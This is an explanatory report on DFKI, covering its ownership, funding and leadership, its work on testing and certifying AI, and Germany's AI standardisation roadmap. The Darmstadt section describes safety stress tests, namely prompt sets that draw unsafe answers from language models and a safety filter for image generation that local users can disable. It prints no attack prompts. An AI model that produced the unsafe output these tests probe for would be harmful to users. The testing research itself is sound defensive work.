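# DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence

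## How DFKI is owned, led and funded

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) is a non-profit research company with its registered office in Kaiserslautern. It has existed since 1988 as a public-private partnership, which public institutions and companies own and steer together. Its task is to link university research with industry by following what companies need from computer science, especially AI, and bringing research results into their products.

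Much of DFKI's recent work concerns trustworthy AI, meaning AI that meets stated requirements such as reliability, transparency, fairness and human oversight. Certification is an independent body's statement that a system meets defined requirements. The requirements and test methods often come from technical standards, which in Germany are handled by the standards institute DIN and by DKE, the commission for electrical and information technology standards. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, gives standards legal weight and sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Among permitted systems, high-risk ones, such as those that sort job applicants, face the strictest requirements. Chatbots and some other systems have disclosure duties, and most remaining uses carry few or no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do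 many kinds of task. The European Commission can request a harmonised standard that spells out the legal requirements in technical terms. Once the EU's Official Journal cites that standard, the law presumes that a product following it meets the corresponding duties.

### Shareholders and boards

DFKI is a GmbH, a German limited company. According to DFKI's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2020 bis zum 31.12.2020*, its audited accounts for 2020, the share capital is €2.08 million, in 40 shares of €52,000. At the end of that year, 33 shareholders held one share each, and DFKI held the other seven, which it aimed to pass on to suitable companies. Three of the 33 were public bodies. Private owners therefore had a large majority, but each held only 2.5% of the capital.

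In early 2023 DFKI (2023) published the names of its 33 shareholders. They included BMW, Volkswagen, Bosch, Airbus, SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Google, Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, along with the universities of Kaiserslautern-Landau, Bremen and Saarland and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large organisation for applied research. The number of outside shares was the same at the end of 2025. DFKI's newest balance sheet, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, shows the company's own holding back at the value of seven shares, after eight a year earlier.

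The supervisory board is the best guide to DFKI's present owners, because shareholders send members to it. In August 2026 DFKI listed 38 members. Companies had sent 26, the federal research ministry and five state ministries had together sent six, and universities had sent four. Fraunhofer had one seat, and so did the investment company KIBG, whose delegate, Reinhard Karger, was also DFKI's corporate spokesperson in 2023. The industrial services group Bilfinger was on the 2023 shareholder list but no longer had a seat, while the Technical University of Darmstadt was not on that list but had gained one. Deutsche Börse, the stock exchange operator, also had no seat, but it had already waived its right to one while it was a shareholder.

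The ministries are represented on this board, although no ministry was on the 2023 list of owners. The board appoints the managing directors and oversees the accounting. Shareholders approve the annual accounts and decide how to use any surplus. The 2021 surplus went almost entirely into reserves.

The Scientific Advisory Board, whose members are outside academics, has the narrower job of auditing the progress and results of DFKI's state-funded projects twice a year. The description of its job does not include contract research for companies, an omission that matters when assessing conflicts of interest.

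### From a grant to a prototype

Most projects start with a public call for proposals. DFKI applies alone or with universities and companies, and one of its research departments then does the work within a fixed budget and period. The funder often pays only part of the cost. Federal money arrives only after DFKI has submitted quarterly cost statements, so DFKI has to advance the money itself.

Profit margins on industry contracts are meant to cover the remaining costs of DFKI's partly funded public projects. If orders from companies fall, DFKI can afford fewer of these projects, a risk that management named in the 2020 accounts.

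A project may produce a product function, a prototype or something patentable. EU rules on state aid for research require DFKI to make publicly funded results available without favouring particular companies. The results can then be taken further in several ways. A company may order further development, as shareholders regularly do; in 2020 DFKI worked on Google's TensorFlow software and on a small robotic vehicle for Volkswagen. A wholly owned subsidiary, DFKI Industrials, takes on work closer to a finished product. Staff may also leave for a company or a professorship, or found a spin-off. Spin-offs do not always last; one that made multilingual communication software for mobile devices, in which DFKI held 3.68%, dissolved in February 2021, and the stake had no sale value.

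### Size and money

The February 2026 version of DFKI's *Company Profile* lists 29 research departments, about 960 staff, 600 graduate students and more than 560 projects. DFKI has research facilities in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Darmstadt and Lower Saxony (Oldenburg and Osnabrück), laboratories in Berlin and Lübeck, and a branch office in Trier.

Most of the growth happened before 2023. DFKI (2018) reported 539 professional staff and 415 graduate students for 2017. By early 2023 the figures were about 925 and 630, close to today's. These profiles are publicity, so their details deserve some caution. DFKI reported in the 2023 version that more than 170 former staff members had become professors, but in the 2026 version it reported more than 160, although a cumulative total cannot fall.

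DFKI (2022) put its "financial volume" at €56.6 million for 2019, €76.3 million for 2021 and an estimated €82.8 million for 2022. The newest accounts use a different measure, total output, which is sales plus the change in the value of unfinished projects. In 2025, sales were €119.6 million, but the value of unfinished projects fell by €25.8 million as DFKI completed and billed work, so total output was €93.8 million. This was slightly below the €96.2 million of 2024 but above the €73.4 million of 2020. Staff costs in 2025 were €72.1 million, and DFKI made a surplus of about €48,000, after a loss of about €331,000 the year before.

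Public grants supply most of this. DFKI has to declare them in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists 22 funders for 2025 and gives each amount as a narrow range. The amounts total about €71 million.

| Public grants to DFKI, 2025 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Federal research ministry | €25.5 million |
| Other federal ministries | €17.5 million |
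| Six federal states | €17.8 million |
| European Commission | €8.6 million |
| Other public funders | €1.5 million |

That equals roughly three quarters of total output, although a year's grants may not exactly match the work done that year. The 2020 accounts are more informative about industry's share. Industry paid for €8.9 million of that year's €64.6 million order volume, or 13.8%, down from 20.2% in 2019, a drop DFKI blamed on the pandemic. If the current share is anywhere near those levels, companies fund only a small part of DFKI even though they own most of it.

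DFKI declares in the register that it has no institutional basic funding and is financed by the projects it wins, and all its federal money does come as individual project grants. But after an international commission evaluated the company for the research ministry, DFKI's *Successful evaluation* (2022) announced up to €22 million a year from the federal and state governments, including up to €11 million a year from the ministry for seven years. The states also tie their grants to AI research at a particular site, such as Bremen or Saarbrücken. Although DFKI has to apply for this money, it serves much of the purpose of basic funding because it is promised years ahead and tied to a location.

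German budget law forbids organisations funded mainly by federal grants from paying their staff better than comparable federal employees. In May 2017 the Federal Court of Audit reported on the research ministry's grant practice, and the research and economics ministries then froze new funding for DFKI. They lifted the freeze provisionally in early 2018, on condition that DFKI prove its compliance by November. DFKI built a database that compared every employment contract with the public pay scale. The economics ministry accepted this method in 2019, and the research ministry began its own audit in 2021.

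A finding against DFKI could have ended its federal and state funding and forced it to repay earlier grants. But DFKI's management believed that complying with the rule was causing it to lose leading AI researchers. An amendment to the budget law has since eased the rule for research institutes, according to *Novellierung des Haushaltsgesetzes beseitigt Hindernis für innovations- und transferorientierte Forschung*, a statement by the Zuse-Gemeinschaft, an association of industrial research institutes. It is less clear whether DFKI benefits, and in its code of conduct it still describes itself as subject to the rule.

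### Leadership

Wolfgang Wahlster, a computer scientist from Saarland University, led DFKI for much of its history. In its 2020 accounts, DFKI credited him with 30 years of work for the company and called him the long-serving chair of its management. He therefore probably started close to its founding in 1988, though not necessarily as managing director. After giving up the post, he stayed on as "Chief Executive Advisor". He also chaired the steering group of Germany's roadmap for AI standards.

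His successor, Jana Koehler, held the post for only some months. She and the supervisory board ended her appointment by mutual agreement on 7 November 2019 (DFKI, 2019). She said the job had left too little time for her own research, and she was to lead a new department, Algorithmic Business and Production. The management board list of July 2026 included neither her nor that department.

The board appointed Antonio Krüger the same day. He works on human-machine interaction, has been a professor at Saarland University since 2009, and still heads a DFKI department as well as being chief executive. He also takes part in public debates on AI regulation and safety. He was the only managing director for almost a year, because Walter Olthoff, who had run the commercial side since 1997, left in May 2020 and Helmut Ditzer did not start until May 2021. Krüger and Ditzer were still the two managing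 directors in June 2026, and Krüger's official DFKI profile, *Antonio Krüger*, listed him as chief executive in November 2026. DFKI's *Managing Directors & Management Board* lists four site directors and a management board of department heads under them.

Recent chairs of the supervisory board have come from different shareholders. Gabriël Clemens of the energy company VSE became chair in 2019, followed by Ferri Abolhassan of Deutsche Telekom in 2022. On 20 November 2025, the board elected Oscar-Werner Reif, chief technology officer of the laboratory and biotechnology supplier Sartorius, for a three-year term (DFKI, 2025). Lutz Rumkorf of the science ministry of Rhineland-Palatinate became his deputy. Both held these posts in August 2026.

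### Agreements with Inria and Mila

DFKI has worked for several years on a partnership with Inria, the French national institute for computer science. In its 2020 accounts, it reported a cooperation agreement and plans for joint research. It also hoped for a French-German centre for "certified AI" and said the German government supported the idea. By November 2026, it had announced that the two institutes were establishing a French-German Center on AI, which Krüger described as open to others. It had also announced a partnership with Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, at the ALL IN conference there, presenting it as closer AI cooperation between Canada and Germany.

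Both notices are a sentence or two long and include no date, budget or number of posts. They show an intention to cooperate. The centre with Inria has the longer history, and its original purpose, certification, is close to DFKI's own testing work.

### The "blueprint" and its conflicts of interest

DFKI writes in its company profile that its model is "nationally and internationally considered a blueprint" for organising application-inspired research, but it names no one who holds this view and no institute that has copied the model. The better evidence is that German states and universities have wanted to join. Trier became a branch in 2020, Lübeck in 2021, and the Darmstadt laboratory opened in 2022. This shows demand for a DFKI site, which brings research money and industrial contacts, but it is weaker evidence that others would build such a company from scratch. The pay dispute is a reason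 to hesitate, because DFKI had to follow public pay rules despite the private majority among its owners, while competing with technology companies for the same researchers.

Industry ownership lets DFKI's researchers learn early which problems companies want solved, and it gives companies access to research and staff. The companies' contracts also help pay DFKI's part of the cost of public projects. When the reinsurer Munich Re bought a share, DFKI's *Munich Re to become a shareholder in the German Research Center* (2019) described the purpose as connecting research with practical application. Sartorius has had its own AI laboratory at DFKI in Kaiserslautern since 2019 and uses the lab's results in its products.

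DFKI's ownership can create a conflict of interest when it develops tests for AI, as it does in the research consortium CERTAIN and the government-initiated programme MISSION KI. Google, Microsoft, SAP, Bosch and other owners sell or use systems that could one day be assessed with such tests. They would gain from criteria that their products already meet, or from knowing the tests before their competitors do. Even if no one tries to buy a result, a department that depends on follow-on contracts may choose test cases that its partners find reasonable. There is a similar concern, on a smaller scale, about donations. Intel, a shareholder with a seat on the board, gave DFKI between €330,000 and €340,000 for basic AI research in 2025, nearly all the donations DFKI received that year.

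This argument is based on the company's structure, not on a documented case of a shareholder influencing a test. The auditors' 2017 complaint was about pay. A company with one share in 40 also cannot dictate policy alone, and public funders could hurt DFKI far more by leaving than any single owner could. DFKI says it carries out research contracts for shareholders on the same terms it would give to strangers. Its *Code of Conduct* requires all employees, including the managing directors, to make business decisions solely in DFKI's interest, and generally limits gifts from business partners to €50. A separate policy on good scientific practice follows the code of the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of basic research.

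These rules mostly cover the conduct of individuals. The code's chapter on conflicts of interest, for instance, has sections on second jobs, stakes in other companies and the employment of relatives. Testing a shareholder's product raises a different problem, which the Scientific Advisory Board might not see because its remit is state-funded projects. Useful safeguards would be publishing the test methods, disclosing which owners helped write them, and having a separate body issue any certificate.

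## Research on testing and certifying AI systems

Testers of ordinary software can compare a program with its specification, for example by checking that a payroll program applies the tax rate set by law. A system that learns from examples has no such specification. Developers of a skin cancer detector train it on thousands of labelled images until its answers mostly match the labels, but nobody writes down the rule by which it distinguishes a mole from a melanoma. Before testing it, someone has to decide what to measure and under which conditions.

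*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), a paper from outside DFKI, lists what a statistical test needs: a definition of the cases the system will handle in use, a minimum performance that depends on the risk, and independent random samples. For the skin cancer detector, the definition would cover the patients, cameras and kinds of lesion. Testers would then draw cases at random from that population and keep them out of training. If the detector got all 300 cases in a sample right, they could be about 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would do so only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result would not apply to a hospital with different cameras or patients.

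The paper criticises the AI Act for failing to put such tests at the centre of its assessments. It treats requirements such as human oversight as secondary. But customers and regulators also want to know whether a system is fair or transparent, which is harder to express as an error rate.

### MISSION KI: from a value to a verdict

MISSION KI, a programme led by acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, tried to make such qualities testable. It also covered data sharing and support for start-ups, and ran from May 2023 to December 2025 with €32.5 million from the federal digital ministry, according to acatech's *MISSION KI*. In November 2025 the partners presented a voluntary quality standard and a digital testing portal, according to *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) by VDE, an association for electrical engineering and information technology. VDE helped write the standard,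 which is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold.

*MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's international catalogue of AI tools, describes the procedure. A company first sets out what its system is for and how it works, then analyses how much protection each of six values needs in that use. Reliability always matters, but non-discrimination matters little for software that distributes electricity, for example, because it decides on technical grounds.

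Suppose a company assesses a system that recommends products and finds a high need for protection against discrimination. The standard divides this value into three criteria: avoiding unjustified distortions, accessibility, and participation by those affected. Each criterion has indicators, which are signs that it has been met, and each indicator has observables, which an assessor can check.

A typical indicator for the first criterion would concern the training data. MISSION KI drew on a VDE specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), which has an indicator for whether developers have analysed and documented the characteristics of their data sets, including potential bias and proxies. Proxies are harmless-looking data that stand in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for ethnic origin. The top grade requires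 structured information on every listed characteristic, and partial or unstructured records receive a lower grade.

MISSION KI grades observables from A to D and combines the grades for each criterion. When the need for protection is high, the combined grade must be an A. If the company had checked for bias but not for proxies, and its combined grade fell to B, the recommender would fail.

In this example, the assessor grades the developers' analysis and records, not the recommendations that customers receive. MISSION KI encourages companies to add technical tests, such as comparing error rates between groups, but the OECD describes the verdict as a plausibility check that does not quantify the remaining risk. A pass therefore means that the company's precautions look adequate for the use it described, but does not show how often the system treats people unfairly. The result lapses if the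 company changes the system's purpose or substantially modifies the system, or if conditions change.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge that nobody can simply deduce the observables from the value, and that every level requires normative decisions. It therefore matters who writes the catalogue. One of the two initiators of the VDE specification was a Bosch employee, and two SAP employees worked on it. Both companies are DFKI shareholders.

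MISSION KI has not yet led to certification in the strict sense, because companies assess themselves and outside validation is optional. *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the help with these assessments that VDE has offered since February 2026 at the latest. VDE's consultants analyse the use case with the customer, support the customer throughout the assessment and document the results jointly. This may well improve a product, but the consultants are not independent judges of an assessment they take part in.

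*Mission KI* (2023), acatech's announcement of the consortium, presented the standard as the basis for a voluntary German quality seal for AI. However, VDE's account of the results two years later mentions test reports but no seal, and the OECD catalogue lists no use cases for the standard.

### DFKI's platforms and medical applications

VDE says it developed the standard with the consultancy PwC, two testing organisations and a Fraunhofer institute, and does not name DFKI. DFKI worked mainly on high-risk systems, which the published standard does not cover. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* describes two tools for this work. A quality platform would recommend technologies to developers while they were building a system, and a test platform would use technical tools to measure aspects of the system's trustworthiness.

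DFKI planned to try its methods on five medical applications, which DFKI's *TrustifAI* lists:

- recognising skin cancer in magnified images of the skin;
- spotting risks before an intubation, from medical video;
- supporting decisions on tumour treatment;
- forecasting demand for ambulances;
- training therapists in psychotherapy clinics.

The last of these seems to have changed. In September 2024, the DFKI magazine issue *Vertrauenswürdige KI und Sprachtechnologie* described it as improving treatment plans for psychiatric patients.

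The five are a demanding choice because they need very different tests. An image classifier's answer can be judged right or wrong once a laboratory has examined the tissue. A forecast of ambulance calls can be compared with the calls that later come in. Treatment advice may have no single correct answer, and a good test would also have to check whether doctors relied on the advice too readily.

DFKI also runs the Innovation and Quality Centre in Kaiserslautern with MISSION KI. By spring 2025 the centre was holding workshops and advising companies, including checking the quality of particular applications, according to DFKI's *The Innovation and Quality Centre (IQZ) Kaiserslautern*. The tests on medical applications had not yet taken place. DFKI's project description lists what the tests cover but gives no results, such as error rates or faults found by the test platform. By 2026 the wider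 programme had delivered a standard and a portal, and DFKI had a working advice centre, but it was still unclear whether DFKI's methods for high-risk systems work on real medical software.

### CERTAIN: four routes to a guarantee

The Kaiserslautern centre advises companies, while CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI, focuses on research and on connecting researchers across Europe. The consortium is legally part of DFKI and opened in Saarbrücken on 19 September 2023. According to DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2023), its main goal is technology that provides functional guarantees, meaning checkable assurances that an AI system does what its designers intended. An EU regional development fund and the state of Saarland support it. An unrelated EU project that began in January 2025 is also called CERTAIN.

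DFKI divides the work into four approaches. One is guarantees by design, which come from mechanisms built into the system from the start. One method is to state some of the knowledge explicitly, for instance as a rule that two drugs must never be combined, so that the model does not have to learn it from data. If the software has to check every recommendation against the rule, an engineer can verify that it never breaks the rule.

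Guarantees by tools come from testing a system under many conditions, including simulated ones. A tester might run the same driving scene in fog, at night and with a dirty camera. The results cover the simulated conditions, and the tester still has to show that these resemble those on real roads.

Researchers can seek guarantees about a model by studying how it works internally. Simon Ostermann, a computational linguist at DFKI, described in the DFKI magazine how his group uses mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering a neural network to find out which parts produce which behaviour. The group wants to know whether language models can learn complex rules or only reproduce facts. Ostermann pointed to studies that traced sexist answers to particular components, which researchers could then switch off. Switching off a component can remove a known fault, but it does not prove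 that no other component produces the same behaviour.

Guarantees by interaction rely on human feedback during learning. For example, people might compare two answers, and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. "Guarantee" is too strong a word for this, because feedback changes a model's tendencies without limiting what it can do. The four routes are better understood as sources of evidence, of which explicit design constraints come closest to a real guarantee.

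Philipp Slusallek, one of CERTAIN's leaders, said at the launch that AI's ethics can be discussed meaningfully "only on the basis of guarantees". Promises of fairness do mean little if the software behaves unpredictably. But the ethics are hard to separate from the guarantees. Tuning a cancer detector to miss fewer tumours can cause more false alarms, so deciding what counts as working properly already means judging whose harm matters more.

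CERTAIN has not announced a certified system. At the launch DFKI stressed the need for certificates or seals of quality, but CERTAIN's *A Center for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* later stated that the centre "does not create labels, but real orientation". It also described a training programme on the AI Act meant to lay the groundwork for later certification. CERTAIN's recent news covers conferences and public events, such as evenings on journalism and on authoritarianism in May 2026. DFKI calls the present state of trustworthy AI "very inadequate" in *ToCertain*, its description of the project that funds the centre. The publication shown there, from July 2026, proposes a shared vocabulary for research on cooperation between people and AI. Agreed terms help in writing standards, but they are an early step for a centre in its third year.

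### VeryHuman: what a proof about a robot covers

VeryHuman, a project on walking robots planned for June 2020 to May 2024, sought stronger assurance by using formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property. According to DFKI's *VeryHuman*, deep learning makes this difficult because a neural network offers no suitable level of abstraction for a proof. A network may turn sensor readings into joint movements using millions of numbers, none of which represents a concept such as "the left foot is on the ground". The team therefore set out to derive such concepts by observing a two-legged robot, RH5, as it walked.

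DFKI reports that the researchers used this approach to produce abstract kinematic models, which describe how the robot's parts move but not the forces involved, and can be checked symbolically. They also modelled the robot's intended behaviour as a hybrid automaton, a mathematical model that combines continuous motion with sudden changes. For a walking robot, one state could be standing on the left foot and another standing on the right. Equations describe how the body moves within each state, and when the swinging foot lands, the automaton jumps to the next one. The team also used these models to define rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and the automaton reduced the number of possibilities the robot had to explore.

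A safety proof on such a model usually shows that, starting from any permitted position, the model never enters an unsafe state under any disturbance it allows. The disturbances might be pushes up to a certain strength, and the unsafe states might be those from which the robot can no longer avoid a fall. The proof applies to the real robot only if the model includes everything the robot can do under those conditions. A worn joint, a slippery floor or a push stronger than the model allows can mean that the proof no longer applies, even if the mathematics is correct.

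In *Trustworthy AI*, however, DFKI states that VeryHuman's approach proves that a robot will behave safely and stably "in any situation". It does not define "safely" or "stably" there or give the starting positions or disturbances, so a reader cannot tell which property the team proved. At most, the statement can be true of any situation that the model includes. In its report of the results, DFKI is more cautious and writes of reducing the risk of misbehaviour. While the project was under way, the DFKI roboticist Shivesh Kumar wrote in *Humanoid Robotics Research at the DFKI Robotics Innovation Center* (2021) that proving complex behaviours was among the challenges and that stability "is not guaranteed" in humanoid walking.

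Engineers can narrow the gap between the model and the real robot by measuring the robot and widening the model's margins until they cover every recorded movement. But wider margins make the proof harder, and recordings never include every floor the robot might walk on, so physical trials remain necessary. RH5 walked at up to 0.43 metres per second (about 1.5 km/h), according to a press release distributed by the German science news service idw. The trials show that the control method works on a real machine, but they do not extend the proof to conditions outside the model.

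DFKI hopes the approach will eventually lead to a certificate for humanoid robots, comparable to the seals issued by Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. The certificate would have to list the floors, loads and speeds it covers, as a crane's certificate lists its maximum load.

### Safety tests for image and language models

Researchers at DFKI's Darmstadt site and the Technical University of Darmstadt have studied systems with no comparable model. They measure how often a generator produces harmful content and look for ways to reduce it.

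In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published Safe Latent Diffusion, a method for reducing inappropriate output from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They collected about 4,700 prompts that real users had written and that tended to produce hateful, violent, sexual or otherwise inappropriate images, often without explicit wording. They generated ten images for each prompt and used automatic classifiers to judge them. The unmodified generator produced inappropriate images about 39% of the time, and the method's strongest setting cut this by more than three quarters.

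Safe Latent Diffusion needs no retraining. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step, and at each step the prompt pulls the picture towards what the user asked for. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a second text that describes unsafe content and pushes the picture away from it. However, anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can turn this off. The measured improvement also depends on classifiers, which can misjudge images.

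In December 2024, Felix Friedrich and colleagues introduced M-ALERT, a set of 75,000 prompts that test whether a language model gives unsafe answers, with 15,000 prompts each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In the first version of the study, they tested ten models and found large differences in safety between languages. Meta's Llama 3.2 often gave unsafe answers about tax crime in Italian but not in the other languages. Many models gave unsafe answers about cannabis in all five languages.

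The models in both studies are now old, but M-ALERT still shows why certification can't rely on English tests alone, since they are weak evidence about a product that people will use in German. Translation can distort the comparison between languages, because it may make a prompt milder or clearer.

The group's more recent work includes LlavaGuard, a family of models it presented at a machine learning conference in 2025. The models check an image against a written safety policy and return a rating, a category and a reason. An operator can change the policy without retraining the model, which is useful where rules differ between countries or between a school and a hospital. Because LlavaGuard is also a learned system, its error rate needs testing.

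### General-purpose models and agents

It is doubtful whether methods for narrow systems carry over to general-purpose models. The statistical test described earlier begins by defining the cases that the system will meet, and nobody can list them all for a model that writes both contracts and medical advice. A verdict under the MISSION KI standard lapses when a system's purpose changes, and general-purpose models are built to be used for changing purposes. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, add a further difficulty because each action changes the situation for the next, so a small error can lead to circumstances that no tester sampled. A hybrid automaton can describe a walking robot because walking has a few recurring phases, but office work and programming have no such short list of phases.

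In the September 2024 issue of the DFKI magazine, DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, wrote that current technology met the requirements for high-risk systems only to a limited extent and that large language models in particular were opaque. He argued that this severely restricted their use in fields such as medicine and law. In his view, part of the problem was that providers often withheld the training data, methods and settings that outsiders would need to evaluate them.

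One of his answers is openness. DFKI initiated Occiglot, a research collective that develops open language models for Europe and by then had collected about 230 million cleaned documents in ten languages. But to save computing power, Occiglot builds on models that Meta and the French company Mistral had trained on undocumented data, so outsiders can examine what Occiglot added but not all the data used to train its models.

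DFKI researchers have also proposed more fundamental changes to how AI systems are built. Krüger called for research into guarantees for algorithms. In the same issue, André Meyer-Vitali, a principal investigator at CERTAIN, argued for neurosymbolic systems, which combine learned components with formalised knowledge. He said these could be easier to validate and hold to account, and that explicit knowledge could steer learning and make it more robust. He wanted to build on existing AI rather than start over, and expected the next generation to combine machine learning with older techniques such as logical reasoning, search and planning.

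Meyer-Vitali also argued that deep learning only captures complex statistical relationships and builds no real understanding of a problem. This is the weaker part of his case. Ostermann, interviewed alongside him, said whether language models learn rules was an open question. The argument for neurosymbolic systems does not depend on the answer, because a model might understand medicine very well and still be impossible to check from outside.

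The difficulty is that a formal rule can work as designed and still give a wrong result if the learned component supplies it with wrong data. In a hospital system, for example, engineers could prove that a rule always blocks prescriptions above a maximum dose. But if a learned component misreads the patient's weight in a doctor's letter, the rule could still approve the wrong dose. Someone also has to write the rules, which is feasible for drug doses but much harder for an agent that might be asked to do almost anything. Neurosymbolic design is therefore most promising for limited tasks with settled rules, where it can reduce the part of a system that engineers can assess only with statistical tests.

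## DFKI's part in the German Standardization Roadmap on AI

A test result can support a certificate only if there is an agreed requirement to compare it with. In 2019 many of these requirements did not exist for AI, so Germany's economics ministry had DIN find out which standards were available and which were missing. DIN and its electrical counterpart DKE published the findings in 2020 as the *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*, and released an enlarged edition in 2022.

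The roadmap is an inventory and a work plan, not a standard, so certifiers cannot assess products against it. When work began in October 2019, Wolfgang Wahlster described it in an announcement by DIN (2019) as an overview of existing standards and of missing ones, ranked by urgency. His main concerns were quality, traceability, explainability and reliability.

The project also had economic aims. In the foreword to the first edition, Wahlster and DIN's chairman, Christoph Winterhalter, wrote that standards save €17 billion a year in Germany, and they expected AI standards to open foreign markets to smaller companies. In the second edition's foreword, they hoped that standardisation would make the "often critical public debate on AI risks" more objective, so that companies would invest.

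### DFKI's seats

DFKI's best-documented contribution was to the project's leadership. The ministry and DIN founded an 18-member steering group on 1 August 2019, according to DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019). Wahlster, by then DFKI's Chief Executive Advisor, headed it. On the membership list, however, he represented Plattform Lernende Systeme, a national AI forum, and DFKI's own seat went to Jana Koehler, then its chief executive. The final list in DIN's *Steering group for the Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still names her as DFKI's member and omits her successor, Antonio Krüger.

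The steering group decided the roadmap's structure and strategic direction. The group grew to 20 members, met six times in 2020 and agreed the final recommendations by consensus with the heads of the seven working groups. The working groups, which had 185 authors and 88 other participants, produced the detailed analysis. DFKI can therefore take some credit for the priorities, but much less for the roadmap as a whole.

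In May 2021 three federal ministries replaced the steering group with a coordination group, whose task was to put the recommendations into practice. DIN lists Krüger as the group's member for DFKI and Wahlster again for Plattform Lernende Systeme. Wahlster and Winterhalter edited both editions of the roadmap, and Wahlster signed both forewords with his DFKI title.

Employees of Bosch and Microsoft, both DFKI shareholders, sat on the steering group. DFKI also had its own interest, because it depends on project grants and the group called for a national programme on testing AI. But the group needed consensus, which limited what any one member could push through, and it also included ministries and the association of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

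### The first edition and "Trusted AI"

The working groups of the first edition covered basic concepts, ethics, certification, IT security, industrial automation, mobility and medicine. From their results the steering group drew five main recommendations:

- create data reference models, so that AI systems from different companies can exchange data;
- write a basic security standard that combines existing IT tests and adds what is specific to AI;
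- design a quick initial check of how critical a system is;
- start a national programme called "Trusted AI" to develop tests;
- study practical uses of AI to find out which standards they need.

The criticality check was meant to avoid unnecessary work on harmless systems. An assessor would ask whether a system decides about people, their possessions or access to scarce resources in a way that could endanger fundamental rights or democratic values. Software that allocates hospital beds would need a closer look than software that sorts screws, which would pass at once. The European Commission proposed a similar risk classification in its draft AI Act the following year.

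The "Trusted AI" programme was closest to DFKI's own research. DIN's *Recommendations for action of the Standardization Roadmap AI* argues that the programme was needed because AI had no reliable quality criteria or test procedures, which endangered the technology's growth. The programme would develop reproducible tests for properties such as reliability, robustness and functional safety. Standards would then set the requirements, and certifiers would compare the test results with them.

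For example, a standard might require a system that recognises road signs to work in heavy rain. The test procedure would have to specify the images, the amount of rain and the pass mark precisely enough for two laboratories to reach the same result. Wahlster and Winterhalter acknowledged that the necessary quality metrics and test profiles still needed considerable research, but they expected Germany to be able to build the world's first certification programme of its kind.

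Little of this had happened by February 2024. DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) lists only one follow-up to "Trusted AI", a research project called Zertifizierte KI ("certified AI").

### The second edition

More than 570 experts worked on the second edition from January 2022. They covered nine topics, three of them new: financial services, energy and the environment, and sociotechnical systems, or how people, organisations and technology work together. In their first main recommendation, they returned to "Trusted AI" and called for standardising and validating a programme to assess and certify trustworthy AI across all industries.

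A separate recommendation dealt with medical systems that continue to learn after they enter use. These are difficult to certify because a certificate covers the version the tester examined. If a diagnostic system learns from each new patient, the hospital may be using a noticeably different version a year later. Assessors would need rules on how much a system may change before it needs retesting.

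The table lists the six main recommendations alongside the follow-up that DIN reported two years later in *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024). ISO and IEC are the two main international standards organisations.

| Main recommendation, 2022 | Follow-up by December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Certification programme for trustworthy AI in all industries | Draft standard ISO/IEC 42006; project AICRIS |
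| Data infrastructure and data quality standards | ISO/IEC 5259 series; a planned technical report |
| People as part of the system throughout its life | Under discussion in a DIN committee |
| Assessment of medical systems that keep learning | Seven items, including a draft standard for dentistry |
| Secure and trusted AI in mobility | Thirteen items, including a specification on uncertainty in machine learning |
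| Data standards and modelling for efficient, sustainable AI | Nine items, including a standard on AI terminology |

### From a recommendation to a draft standard

The first recommendation, for a certification programme, led at international level to ISO/IEC 42006, which was still a draft in December 2024. DIN and DKE have a joint committee on AI that agrees the German position on proposed standards and sends delegates to the European and international committees. Only experts active in the German committee can become delegates.

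ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning a company's procedures for developing and supervising AI. Like a MISSION KI assessment, such an audit does not by itself measure how the product behaves. The draft therefore met part of the recommendation by regulating the certifiers, but it did not specify how to test the product. A different international working group deals with assessment schemes for AI systems themselves, and a German group on conformity follows its work.

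DIN counted the same draft towards three of the six recommendations, including those on medicine and mobility, and did the same with AICRIS. The long lists in the table therefore overstate the amount of separate work. They also do not show that the roadmap caused the work, since experts from many countries write ISO and IEC standards and may have chosen the same subjects without it.

Some of the items are DIN SPECs, specifications that need less agreement than a full standard. They suit a fast-moving field because DIN can publish them without the public objection procedure, usually four months long, that a German standard must go through. One of them, DIN SPEC 92006, sets requirements for AI testing tools, which is close to what "Trusted AI" was meant to deliver.

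### How many needs DIN met

DIN counts 83 needs for action in the first edition, 46 of them for standards bodies. It counts 122 in the second, including 88 for standards bodies, 14 for researchers and 9 for legislators. The second edition itself lists 116 needs, to which DIN later added the six main recommendations.

In December 2024 DIN sorted the 88 needs for standards bodies into six groups, ranging from those that nobody had yet dealt with to those it had met. The largest group held 35% of the needs, so DIN had fully met at most about 31. For the first edition, published more than three years earlier, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 19 out of 46. The true numbers may be much lower. Most of the gaps the roadmap identified were still open, but standards usually take years, so this doesn't mean that the roadmap had failed.

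DIN also reported that work on the second edition had brought 346 AI experts into standardisation, 85 of them in standards committees and the rest in working groups. These experts may matter more than the number of needs identified, because a need can't be met until someone is willing to write the standard.

### European standards in late 2026

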